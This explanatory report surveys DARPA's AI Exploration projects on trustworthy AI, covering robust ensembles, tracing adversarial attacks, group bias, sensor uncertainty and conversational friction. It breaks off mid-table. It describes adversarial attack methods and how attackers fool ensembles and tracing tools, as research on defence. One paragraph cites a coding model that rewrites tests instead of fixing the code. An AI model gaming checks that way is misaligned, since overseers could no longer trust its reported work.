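# DARPA's AI Exploration projects on trust, robustness and guarantees, and how they compare with civilian AI safety research

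## What AI Exploration is and which of its projects concern trust

AI Exploration (AIE) is a funding scheme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The scheme began in July 2018 and pays universities and companies to find out quickly whether a new idea in artificial intelligence is feasible. Each call for proposals, or AIE opportunity, covers one topic, and each winning team receives at most $1 million for at most 18 months of work.

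Five of the topics concern when people can trust an AI system. In Quantifying Ensemble Diversity for Robust Machine Learning (QED for RML), DARPA wanted a theory of which groups of models withstand attack. In Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), it wanted software that could identify an attacker's tools from the attack. Understanding Group Biases (UGB) aimed to study human groups through the biases that models learn from data. Enabling Confidence dealt with error estimates for machine learning outputs, and Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) with people who accept a chatbot's advice too readily. DARPA solicited Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a search for mathematical guarantees of how an AI system will perform, separately and on different terms, though it is often mentioned alongside these five.

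DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its program managers, who work in a handful of technical offices, pick a problem, write the call for proposals and choose outside teams to do the research. The terms of the award therefore affect a good deal of what they can learn from a project, and AIE's terms are unusual.

### Four terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, may label a photograph of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign after someone adjusts some of its pixels, even though a human viewer notices no change. DARPA noted in its call for QED for RML, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA issues machine learning funding opp*, that attacks can cause confident errors even when the attacker lacks detailed knowledge of the algorithm or its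 training data.

An ensemble is a set of models that together produce one answer, for instance by voting. If the altered stop sign fools one classifier out of three, the other two outvote it. But an attack built against one model often works on others, so the same alteration may fool all three, and then the ensemble gives no protection.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a weather model gives an 80 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days. The model is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of them, and overconfident if it rains on only 55. In the second case, its forecasts still carry some information, but anyone who relies on the stated probabilities will plan badly.

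Misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims that its developers or operators did not intend, is a central worry of civilian AI safety research. A programmer might ask a coding model to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the model might rewrite the tests instead. Nobody has attacked the model, and better calibration would not have prevented this. The AIE calls on trust dealt with other sources of trouble, such as attackers, noisy sensors and uncritical users.

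### How an award works

DARPA modeled AIE on "Disruptioneering", a fast-track process that its Defense Sciences Office already used, and opened the new scheme to the whole agency. In *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), DARPA promised to start work within three months of announcing a topic. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) sets out the detailed rules. It stayed open for a year, and the agency issued the individual calls under it.

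Applicants have little time to write proposals. DARPA released the QED for RML call on 1 July, with proposals due by 30 July. In Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue to help warfighters* (2023) reported on 27 November that DARPA had issued the FACT call the week before, with proposals due on 14 December. One winning team announced its contract in *DARPA FACT AIE Award* (2024) on 23 February, about three months after the call. A later rule, which OrangeSlices AI reproduced from the most recent announcement, lets DARPA break off talks with a selected team that has not signed within 90 days of the call.

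Each project has two phases, a feasibility study of roughly three to nine months and then a possible proof of concept of roughly nine to fifteen months. DARPA can commit to the feasibility study alone and decide on the second phase after considering the results and its own budget. For one project under UGB, the University of Pittsburgh reported a total award value of $912,072, with $149,978, or about a sixth, for the base year. The cap of $1 million covers both phases and includes any share of the cost that the researchers pay themselves.

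The contract is an "Other Transaction", a type of agreement outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for ordinary US government purchases. The two sides can negotiate terms that the regulation would otherwise set, and DARPA supplies a model agreement to shorten the talks. DARPA pays a fixed sum for each milestone the team reaches. The agency hoped this simpler procedure would also attract organizations that do not normally work for the government.

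DARPA described the goal of an AIE project as finding out whether a very risky idea works and whether the area "is ready for increased investment", so a well-run study that finds the idea doesn't work still succeeds. A million dollars over a year and a half can pay a small group to develop an algorithm, prove some theorems and try out a prototype, but not normally to build a fielded system, which would need integration with military equipment, trials under realistic conditions and years of maintenance. DARPA planned no purchases at the end of the two phases, though it kept the right to extend an agreement for more prototype work, or to award a production contract to a team that had completed its prototype project. At the launch, Peter Highnam, then the agency's deputy director, described the more usual hope that successful projects "could lead to larger research and development programs".

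The lack of a deployed product is therefore very weak evidence about whether a project's research succeeded. The published papers may also be an incomplete record of the results, because DARPA expected that some teams would need its permission before publishing, even though proposals had to be unclassified.

### From AI Next to AI Forward

In September 2018, two months after launching AIE, DARPA made it part of the new AI Next campaign, announced as an investment of more than $2 billion over several years in new and existing programs. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* divides the work into five areas: new capabilities, robust AI, adversarial AI, high-performance AI and next-generation AI. Two of these, robust AI and adversarial AI, concern trust. Under robust AI, DARPA acknowledged that the ways in which AI systems fail "are poorly understood" and promised theoretical and experimental work on them.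 Under adversarial AI, it listed manipulated inputs, corrupted training data and ordinary software vulnerabilities. QED for RML and RED fit in this area.

At the time, DARPA divided the history of AI into a "first wave" of hand-written rules, as in tax software, and a "second wave" of statistical learning from large datasets. The agency wanted AIE to produce a "third wave" of machines that adapt to context and work with people as partners. The trust projects were more modest, and most dealt with known weaknesses of second-wave systems, which were already in use.

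DARPA has since marked AI Next as complete. Its successor, AI Forward, began with two workshops in the summer of 2023, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government proposed new directions for research. Trustworthiness, which had been one concern among several in AI Next, became the purpose of the whole initiative. In DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency named three lines of research that it considered essential:

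- foundational theory, to establish what AI systems can do, where the limits of a particular system lie and what guardrails it needs;
- AI engineering, to build systems that predictably work as intended outside the laboratory;
- human-AI teaming, to make systems into trustworthy teammates for people of varied backgrounds.

DARPA presented further AIE opportunities as the next phase of this work, and at least one of the five trust topics came out of it. DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* says that the workshops informed FACT. The project belongs under human-AI teaming but fits a little awkwardly there, because DARPA wanted "fluent, intuitive" teammates, while FACT was meant to add friction, meaning deliberate pauses and questions that make a user reconsider.

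### Whether the scheme is still open

Researchers can submit an AIE proposal only while DARPA's standing announcement and a call under it are in force. DARPA has replaced the announcement several times. C4ISRNET covered a renewal in August 2019, and *DARPA Releases Program Announcement for AI Exploration Initiative* (Cooper, 2023) covered another in August 2023. The latest known version, *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (DARPA, 2024), numbered DARPA-PA-25-03, opened on 5 December 2024 and closed on 4 December 2025. The notice became inactive on 3 January 2026.

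No successor has come to light since, so AIE appears to be dormant as of December 2026. DARPA has not necessarily ended it, since the agency could revive it with a single notice.

DARPA has continued to make fast, small awards for research on trustworthy AI under other names. Its Defense Sciences Office renewed its own scheme with the *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025). DARPA used that announcement to invite proposals on high-assurance AI, again in two phases and through an Other Transaction, but with a cap of $2 million. This appears to be the CLARA program. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that proposals were due in April 2026 and that DARPA aimed to complete awards within 120 days. The agency has also set up AI Forge, a forum that links university researchers with leading AI companies.

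### The six projects

| Project | Call issued | DARPA office | Type of solicitation | Failure addressed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QED for RML | July 2019 | Not established | AIE opportunity | Altered inputs that fool classifiers | Complete |
| RED | July 2020 | Not established | AIE opportunity | Attacks and falsified media of unknown origin | Planned term over by about spring 2022 |
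| UGB | Not established | Not established | AIE opportunity | Poor understanding of how groups interpret the world differently | Complete |
| Enabling Confidence | June 2022 | Microsystems Technology Office | AIE opportunity | Machine-learning outputs without accurate error statistics | Planned term over by about spring 2024 |
| FACT | November 2023 | Not established | AIE opportunity | Over-reliance on AI systems in conversation | Planned term over by about August 2025 |
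| AIQ | June 2024 | Information Innovation Office | Broad Agency Announcement (full program) | Lack of performance guarantees | Not established |

Some of these entries rely on inference. The call for QED for RML is dated 1 July, with no year, but its parent announcement ran from 20 July 2018 to 20 July 2019, so the year must be 2019. DARPA's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020) gives the date for RED. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA AIE* places the advance notice for Enabling Confidence in May 2022, and the same outlet's *DARPA posts EC AIE opportunity* dates the call itself to 1 June. UGB remains undated because DARPA's *Understanding Group Biases* describes the aim and marks the work complete but gives no year or office.

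"Complete" in the table means that DARPA uses the word on the project's page, as it does for QED for RML and UGB. The other AIE end dates are estimates that allow three months for the award and 18 for the research, except for FACT's, which is 18 months from the announced contract. Extensions could have made any of these dates later. The office names also date from the time of the projects. The list of DARPA's technical offices in *Frontier AI for National Security*, by the program manager Marge (2026), does not include the Information Innovation Office or the Microsystems Technology Office. It does include an Information Processing Techniques Office, whose remit includes AI, and a Multi-X Office that deals with microsystems.

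AIQ is a full program, unlike the AIE projects. DARPA solicited it through *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), a Broad Agency Announcement, which is the agency's usual way to solicit full programs. Any ordinary procurement contract under the announcement follows the federal rules that AIE awards avoid. Full programs can also be far larger. For one that the same office solicited in late 2023, DARPA expected to pay each main team between $8 million and $10 million, at least eight times the AIE maximum.

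DARPA has used both AIE and full programs to fund research on similar subjects. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* solicited a full program on deceptive attacks against AI, a subject close to that of QED for RML. For GARD, DARPA could choose among procurement contracts, cooperative agreements, grants and Other Transactions, while AIE allowed only Other Transactions. Calling AIQ an AIE project therefore misrepresents its scale and what DARPA could reasonably expect from it.

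The grouping of these six projects under trustworthy AI is an analyst's, not DARPA's. DARPA does not list them together in its descriptions of AI Next or AI Forward. It connects FACT with AI Forward, but in a biography of Bryan Jacobs, the manager of Enabling Confidence, it placed that project in a portfolio on "alternative models of computation", beside hardware for computing on encrypted data and a program to reduce the energy used in optimization. It described the project's purpose there as better fusion of data from several sensors. UGB fits the grouping least well, because DARPA wanted to use a known defect of machine learning, its tendency to pick up hidden biases, to study people.

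## The first projects: robust classifiers, attack tracing and group bias

QED for RML, RED and UGB all began from known defects of models that learn from data: altered inputs easily cause them to make errors, and they learn the biases in their training data.

### QED for RML and the case for diverse ensembles

By 2019, researchers had some evidence that an ensemble resists adversarial examples better when its members differ from one another. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) gives a geometric reason. Every classifier has some directions in which a small change to the input causes an error. To fool three classifiers that vote, an attack must move the input in a direction that works against at least two of them, so training that reduces the overlap between these directions leaves the attacker fewer options. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting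 Ensemble Diversity* (2019) instead promotes diversity among the wrong answers. Two classifiers may both label a photograph "cat" while one ranks "dog" second and the other ranks "frog" second. A change that turns one classifier's answer into "dog" is then less likely to do the same to the other.

But nobody knew how much protection a given amount of diversity provides. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) lists this as an open problem, along with the more basic question of how to measure diversity. DARPA also complained that "practice has outpaced theory", and wanted measures of diversity that could support formal guarantees. For example, one might prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer of an ensemble whose diversity exceeds some threshold. The call, which Intelligence Community News reprinted, required each proposal to define diversity and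 name the kinds of attack it should deter. It also mentioned many ways to make classifiers differ, such as the type of model, the network layout and the training procedure, but noted that attacks still seemed to transfer broadly between classifiers.

### A vote among three classifiers

If three classifiers vote and an attack misleads each of them on 30 percent of images, how often the majority is wrong also depends on how the failures overlap.

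| Overlap of the failures | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| No image misleads more than one classifier | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 21.6% |
| The same images mislead all three | 30% |
| Every successful alteration misleads exactly two | 45% |

The 21.6 percent is the sum of the chance that exactly two classifiers fail (3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189) and the chance that all three do (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). In the worst case, a different 15 percent of images misleads each of the three possible pairs. Each classifier still fails on only 30 percent of images, but the majority fails on 45 percent, so the ensemble does worse than any single member.

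If the classifiers fail independently, adding more of them greatly reduces the ensemble's failure rate. With eleven classifiers instead of three, the majority would be wrong only 7.8 percent of the time. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the failure rate of such an ensemble falls exponentially with its size. Another theorem in the paper allows for correlated failures, but the ensemble is robust only if its members are diverse enough to keep the correlation low.

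Independence may be a fair approximation for accidental errors, but an attacker chooses the input. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that assumptions such as independent inputs hold in ordinary use but not under attack. If an attacker could try ten alterations of an image, and each had a separate 21.6 percent chance of winning the vote, at least one would succeed about 91 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the models can search directly for inputs on which the classifiers fail together, by adding up the errors of all three, calculating how each pixel affects the total, and adjusting the pixels to increase it.

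He, Wei and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, two years before DARPA's call. They attacked several combined defenses with full knowledge of how each one worked. One defense combined a general classifier with many specialists, each handling classes that attacks tend to confuse. For every handwritten digit in the test, the attack found an alteration that made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists give the same wrong answer. The alterations had to be 81 percent larger than for a single classifier, but they were still small.

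He and colleagues also combined three detectors of adversarial examples, rejecting an image if any one of them raised an alarm. The average alteration needed for a successful attack rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, but was still too small for a person to see. Images that evaded one detector often evaded another, in as many as 96 percent of cases for one pair. Nobody had trained these defenses specifically to stop attacks from transferring, so the teams in QED for RML could still test whether such training would work.

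### Measuring and training diversity

DARPA funded one such test through QED for RML, at Duke University and Radiance Technologies. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines diversity by whether two models share a weakness. The method slightly alters a photograph, say of a dog, until one model's internal response resembles its response to a ship. A person still sees a dog, but the model now answers "ship". The two models share a weakness if the second also answers "ship", and are diverse if its error, measured against the label "ship", is large. During training, each model learns to give the correct label, "dog", to the images that mislead the others.

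The method worked well against attacks built on other models. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 3 percent of its range. In an ensemble of three trained with the method, only 3 to 6 percent of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70 percent for an earlier diversity method. They then built attacks on separate, ordinary ensembles and tried them on an ensemble of eight. It classified all 30 altered versions of an image correctly for 65.0 percent of images, compared with zero for an ordinary ensemble of eight.

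Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew more. It fell to 32.0 percent if the attacker trained a separate ensemble by the same method and developed attacks on that, and to 10.7 percent if the attacker had full access to the original ensemble. Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks against itself, gave 48.9 percent in the full-access test, but accuracy on unaltered images was 79.4 percent rather than 91.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method spreads weaknesses among the members without removing them, and that it relies on adversarial training and conventional computer security against attackers with inside knowledge.

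DVERGE worked in experiments but did not supply the theory that DARPA wanted. *TRS* (2021) criticised DVERGE and other earlier methods for offering no theoretical account of when attacks transfer. Guo, Qian and colleagues at Nanjing University provided part of such an account in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (2025), with Chinese public funding. They proved that calculating diversity under attack exactly is NP-hard even for two neural networks, so no efficient method is known that works in every case. They therefore used an approximation that treats a model's output as linear near each input.

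The approximation is easiest to follow for squared error. Let *e* be the size of a model's error on the unaltered input, *g* its sensitivity to small changes (the size of its gradient), and ε the largest change that the attacker may make. The worst alteration increases the error from *e* to *e* + ε*g*, so the loss becomes

(*e* + ε*g*)² = *e*² + 2ε*eg* + ε²*g*².

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs has an *e* and a *g* of its own. Comparing its loss with the average loss of its members gives the decomposition:

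**ensemble loss ≈ average individual loss − prediction diversity − gradient diversity − cross diversity**

- Prediction diversity is the average of the members' *e*² minus the ensemble's *e*². It is large when the members' outputs differ.
- Gradient diversity is ε² times the average of the members' *g*² minus the ensemble's *g*². It is large when the members respond to a change in the input in conflicting directions.
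- Cross diversity is 2ε times the average of the members' *eg* minus the ensemble's *eg*. It reflects how errors and sensitivities combine.

For example, suppose one model's output is 1 too high and another's is 1 too low. Both have a sensitivity of 2, but in opposite directions, and ε is 0.5. Each model has a worst-case loss of (1 + 0.5 × 2)² = 4. Averaging the models cancels both the errors and the sensitivities, so the ensemble's loss is zero. Of this reduction of 4, prediction diversity accounts for 1, gradient diversity for 1 and cross diversity for 2.

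Several earlier methods measured diversity only by the angles between the members' gradients. Guo and colleagues show that this measure is incomplete with an example of two ensembles that have the same angles and the same average individual loss, but ensemble losses of 8 and about 7.2. The decomposition also shows that prediction diversity matters most against very small alterations, while the other two terms matter more as the attacker is allowed to make larger ones.

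Guo and colleagues used the theory to design a new training method. They tested an eight-member ensemble on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a demanding suite of attacks, with the same 3 percent limit. It classified 47.9 percent of images correctly, compared with 42.2 percent for the closest rival and 1.7 percent for DVERGE. Most of the advantage over DVERGE probably comes from training the individual members adversarially, which lowers their average loss. When Guo and colleagues removed the part of their method that promotes diversity, accuracy under one of the attacks fell only from 52.0 to 50.8 percent.

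The decomposition is an approximation, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image either. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) does offer a guarantee for ensembles, but it comes from randomized smoothing. The procedure adds random noise to an input many times and counts the ensemble's answers. If it is very likely that one answer wins more than half of the time, a theorem gives a distance within which no alteration can change the smoothed result. Otherwise the system abstains. Sadig and colleagues train each member with a different amount of noise so that attacks transfer less between members. This may enlarge the guaranteed distance, but the proof does not use a measure of diversity.

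DARPA has posted no results for QED for RML, and neither DVERGE nor these later works contain a diversity score that is enough by itself to support a guarantee. Diverse ensembles are still used as a practical defense, however. *AdROD* (2026) applies them to detecting objects such as stop signs in autonomous driving. Attacks succeeded less often as the ensemble grew, but adding more than ten members helped little.

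### RED: from an attack to the tool behind it

Even a robust classifier gives its owner little idea of who attacked it or how. Through *RED*, DARPA set out to recover the attack toolchain, meaning the software and steps that produced a manipulated input or a piece of falsified media. Researchers would first develop algorithms to identify toolchains automatically, then build large databases of known toolchains to compare with new attacks. These two goals correspond roughly to the two phases of an AIE award.

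Different attack methods leave different traces in an image, so it is possible in principle to identify which one was used. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates once how each pixel affects the classifier's error, then raises or lowers every pixel's value by the same small amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps within a fixed limit, so its changes vary more from pixel to pixel. The Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to keep the total change small. Subtracting the original image from the altered one would give a good chance of telling these patterns apart, but the victim of an attack normally has only the altered image.

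In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) looked for traces of the attack in the altered image itself. They estimated the attack's settings using statistics about which pixel values occur together and a filter that brings out fine detail. The title suggests a link with RED, though DARPA's funding of the work is unconfirmed.

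Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) acknowledge RED funding in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*. They trained a neural network to estimate the original image from the altered one. Subtracting that estimate from the altered image gives an estimate of the perturbation, the pattern the attacker added. For training and validation, they applied the FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks to five classifiers and collected 3,000 successful attacks for each of the 15 combinations, or 45,000 images in all.

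Ordinary noise removal restored the pixels fairly accurately, but a classifier gave the restored image the same label as the original in only 42.8 percent of cases. Gong and colleagues therefore also trained their network to produce restored images that the classifier would label the same as the originals, and to estimate perturbations that would cause the same mistake as the real attack when added to the original. This doubled the share of restored images with the right label to 85.7 percent, although the error in the pixels grew somewhat.

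They then tried the network on attacks that were absent from its training:

| Attack | Restored image gets the original's label | Estimated perturbation causes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner (used in training) | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature Attack | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Wasserstein attack | 97.5% | 37.5% |
| Attacker who knows the network | 36.3% | 57.1% |

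The network handled AutoAttack well, but AutoAttack includes variants of PGD, so it is a fairly easy test of how the network handles new attacks. The Wasserstein attack is more informative because it limits alterations in a different way. The network could still repair the image but usually failed to recover the perturbation, which an investigator needs more than the repaired image. The last row is more worrying for practical use, since a capable attacker might well obtain or imitate the tracing software.

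Recovering a perturbation also does not identify the tool that produced it. Gong and colleagues give a single example of that step. They compared the estimated perturbation with those from a library of known attacks and correctly matched a PGD attack on a new classifier with another PGD attack. Their procedure selects the most similar entry, so it would assign a known name even to a new tool. A usable system would need some way to report that an attack matches nothing in the library.

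In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023), a classifier could identify both the attack method and the limit on the perturbation's size when it received the true perturbation. It could not do so from the altered image alone, except for some attacks with large perturbations. Attribution thus depends heavily on recovering the perturbation from the image, a step at which the network of Gong and colleagues struggled with unfamiliar attacks. The 2023 study did not test attackers who adapt to the defense.

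A larger library of attacks would help. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) is similar to the database that DARPA had in mind. It contains 1.5 million attacks on text classifiers from 12 methods and is designed so that others can add new ones. But a library always lags behind new tools. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) shows the effect of such gaps on a related task, detecting falsified media. Leaving any one attack out of the training raised the success rate of attacks on the detectors.

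Even correctly identifying the attack tool might not help much in identifying the attacker. Anyone can implement PGD from its published description, so finding its traces barely narrows the list of suspects. A rare or custom tool would be better evidence, but a library is least likely to contain such tools. DARPA claimed only that a recovered toolchain "may aid in identifying an adversary".

Besides these small studies, DARPA had larger programs on robustness. DARPA's *GARD* describes a search for defenses against broad categories of attack. The program also produced public software for testing these defenses, including the Armory testbed and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presents a 24-month plan for a military red team that would attack the AI in ground vehicles and drones by physical, digital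 and electronic means.

### UGB: bias as an instrument

UGB aimed to use bias in AI as evidence about people, rather than to remove it. According to DARPA's *UGB*, studying cultures involves a trade-off between "thick" data, such as an ethnographer's notes from living with a community, and "big" data, which cover many more people in less depth. A model that picks up unstated assumptions from a large body of text might combine some of the advantages of both. For example, a researcher could train one model on the writing of city dwellers and another on that of farmers, give both the same unfinished sentences about the police, and compare the endings. This might reveal a difference that neither group states openly.

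Tian, Chakrabarty and colleagues tried a similar approach in *Identifying Distributional Perspective Differences from Colingual Groups* (2020), which has no known connection to UGB. They built separate models from English, Chinese and Japanese text and used them to estimate how speakers of each language regard topics such as marriage, corruption and democracy. The estimates correlated highly with human judgments, both about values within a group and about differences between groups. This suggests that the approach is feasible, at least for large language communities and familiar topics.

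It is not known whether it worked in UGB. DARPA has published no findings, and no known paper credits the project, although some may exist outside the main preprint archive. DARPA's Computational Cultural Understanding program later helped pay for *See It from My Perspective* (2024), a study of how language affects cultural bias in models that interpret images.

A reliable tool like this could help a negotiator see why a proposal offends the other side, or help a relief agency predict that a public health message will cause alarm. It could also help people write propaganda that exploits a group's fears.

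The more immediate danger may be that the tool is unreliable. People who post online do not represent everyone in their group, and a model's output also reflects the model. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates the second problem with stories about invented cultures. Although these cultures have no real members, the stories differed according to the combination of model and language. An analyst who found similar variation in descriptions of real cultures could easily mistake it for a fact about people.

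The risk probably increases if analysts ask a general chatbot to speak for a group instead of training a model on the group's own writing. *I Am Not Them* (2024) assigned various cultural identities to chatbots of the time and found that their average bias was 1.8 to 5.2 times as large for out-groups as for in-groups. Such a chatbot could make two groups seem more hostile to each other than they are.

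*Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) used 3,000 street scenes to study how three recent models judge qualities such as safety and beauty. It compared the models' judgments with human ratings by gender, age and country to distinguish cases where a model reproduces a difference between groups, flattens it or reverses it. Flattening would hide a real disagreement from the analyst, and a reversal would attribute each group's view to the other.

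Tian and colleagues could detect such errors because they had human judgments for comparison. Any instrument like the one DARPA imagined would need the same check, preferably with members of the groups concerned, and would need it again as opinions change. That would require some of the slow fieldwork that UGB was supposed to speed up.

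## From 2022: uncertainty, over-reliance and performance guarantees

Enabling Confidence, FACT and AIQ started from the question of how far people and software can rely on a model's output, whereas the earlier projects had started from defects inside models.

### Enabling Confidence and the combination of sensors

A military system may track an aircraft with a radar and a camera at once. It combines their readings by giving more weight to the more precise sensor, which requires an estimate of how large each sensor's errors tend to be. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared error if the errors average zero.

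Suppose one sensor puts a target at 100 m with a variance of 4, which means a typical error of 2 m, and another puts it at 106 m with a variance of 16. If their errors are independent, the most precise weighted average gives each reading a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance:

(100/4 + 106/16) ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 101.2 m

The variance of the result is 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 3.2, which is lower than that of either sensor alone.

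Now suppose the second sensor wrongly reports a variance of 1. It receives 80 percent of the weight instead of 20, and the result moves to 104.8 m. The software reports a variance of 0.8, but the true variance is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 16 = 10.4, which is worse than the variance of 4 from the first sensor alone.

If the errors are related, for instance because haze disturbs both sensors in the same way, the software also needs the covariance, which describes how the errors vary together. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, it would be best to ignore the second sensor, and software that assumed independence would again be overconfident.

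| Case | Combined reading | Claimed variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 100 m | 4 | 4 |
| Both sensors, correct variances, independent errors | 101.2 m | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Second sensor claims a variance of 1 | 104.8 m | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| Correlation of 0.5, which the software ignores | 101.2 m | 3.2 | 4.48 |

A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, repeats this calculation with every new measurement, using a prediction from earlier data in place of the first sensor. An overconfident measurement can therefore cause an error that persists, because the filter moves its estimate too far toward that measurement, records too small a variance, and then gives too little weight to the later measurements that would correct it.

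Neural networks fit badly into this scheme. A network may attach a score of 0.9 to the label "aircraft", but the score may be poorly calibrated, and it does not show how many metres off the position might be. Jacobs called such probabilities "notional" in *Enabling Confidence in AI*, a 2023 slide presentation. Jacobs explained in Defense One's *DARPA's '3rd Wave' AI Aims to Compute Uncertainty Along with Accuracy* that an accurate statistical model of a network's errors takes a lot of computing. One common method runs several networks on the same input and measures how much their answers differ, which multiplies the computing needed and is a serious drawback on a small computer beside a sensor.

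Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, set out to build a system that detects objects in images while estimating the uncertainty of each detection. Its partner, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was to develop a scalable way to keep accurate statistical models inside the deep networks used for detection and tracking. Aurora's announcement covers these aims but no results.

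Jacobs presented a radar example from another contractor, Science & Technology Research (STR). A network estimates the distance and speed of several objects, a second component estimates the uncertainty of those figures, and conventional statistical software uses both to track the objects. The slides compare the estimated uncertainty with the true errors in a color-coded picture. They give no error rates or comparison with other methods, so the example is weak evidence of how well the design worked.

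A simple check is to divide each squared error by the variance the system estimated for it and average the results. The average should be close to 1, but for the overconfident sensor in the example it would be 13. The check matters because DARPA hoped the estimates would change human oversight. Jacobs suggested that statistical confidence could move oversight of tactical defense systems "to a higher level", which presumably means that people would review fewer individual decisions.

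### FACT and the case for slower conversations

With FACT, DARPA wanted people to examine AI outputs more closely. Companies have a commercial incentive to make their AI systems easy to use, and DARPA worried that users would then accept outputs uncritically. It asked for algorithms with three functions:

- track the assumptions, views and intentions of both sides from the dialogue so far;
- assess the consequences of possible actions, and how accountable the system is for its responses;
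- reveal hidden costs and assumptions to the user, prompt critical thinking and propose a change of course where appropriate.

Suppose an officer asks a chatbot for the shortest route for a supply convoy. The system might detect that it has assumed ordinary trucks, work out that heavier vehicles could not cross a bridge on the route, and ask how much the convoy's vehicles weigh before recommending a route. That question is more useful than one of DARPA's sample questions, "Have you explored other options?", which a busy user would soon learn to dismiss. Much of the difficulty is in choosing when to ask and what to ask about.

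BECAREFUL, a FACT team from Northeastern University, the University of Illinois and the University of Southern California, worked on both. In Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you*, team member Malihe Alikhani described a further aim of making models express their uncertainty. For example, a model might tell a patient that it doesn't know the answer and that the patient should call a nurse.

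*Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) sorts friction into five kinds: revealing an assumption, pausing, repeating oneself, giving more detail than the other person requested, and asking a question. Engineering students heard a short lecture on friction and then labeled dialogues. The best agreement between two students was about 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can evidently recognize friction to some extent, but they often disagree about how to label it.

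The team then added three of the five kinds to two existing systems by describing each kind in the prompt, with examples. In MultiWOZ, an assistant handles requests such as finding a hotel or booking a restaurant table. In ALFWorld, an agent in a text-based world does household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a cupboard.

| Friction added | MultiWOZ success | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld dialogue turns |
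|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% | 0 |
| Revealing assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% | 6.1 |
| Asking questions | 59.9% | 59.0% | 8.5 |
| Giving extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% | 9.8 |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% | 13.2 |

In MultiWOZ, the benefit did not require longer conversations, which averaged 4.8 turns both without friction and with all three kinds. In ALFWorld, asking questions reduced physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1, but an agent that combined all three kinds of friction was less successful than one that never spoke. İnan and colleagues suspect that the agent used up its limited steps on talking.

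Another possible explanation for the ALFWorld result is that the agent that asked questions could get information from a user, while the agent without friction had no dialogue at all. Slowing down alone seems to have contributed little, since revealing assumptions and giving extra detail also added several turns but barely raised the success rate.

### Predicting which details are wrong

*Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the same team, tries to identify when a question is worth asking. A booking assistant records what the user wants in "slots", such as the type of attraction and the part of town. If a user asks for a park in the center but the assistant records only "park", it may recommend one on the outskirts, and a trusting user may accept it.

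The team added a small classifier, the accountability head, to a language model to estimate the probability that the user has mentioned each possible slot. In the park example, it gave the missing location a probability of 0.81. The system can then fill in the missing value or ask the user. If the model has recorded a slot to which the classifier gives a very low probability, the system can delete it or ask the user.

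Dey and colleagues tested the method on MultiWOZ with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of turns where the entire record was correct.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With accountability head | With self-correction | With simulated user confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.3% | 67.1% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Mistral | 65.9% | 68.6% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemma | 62.1% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

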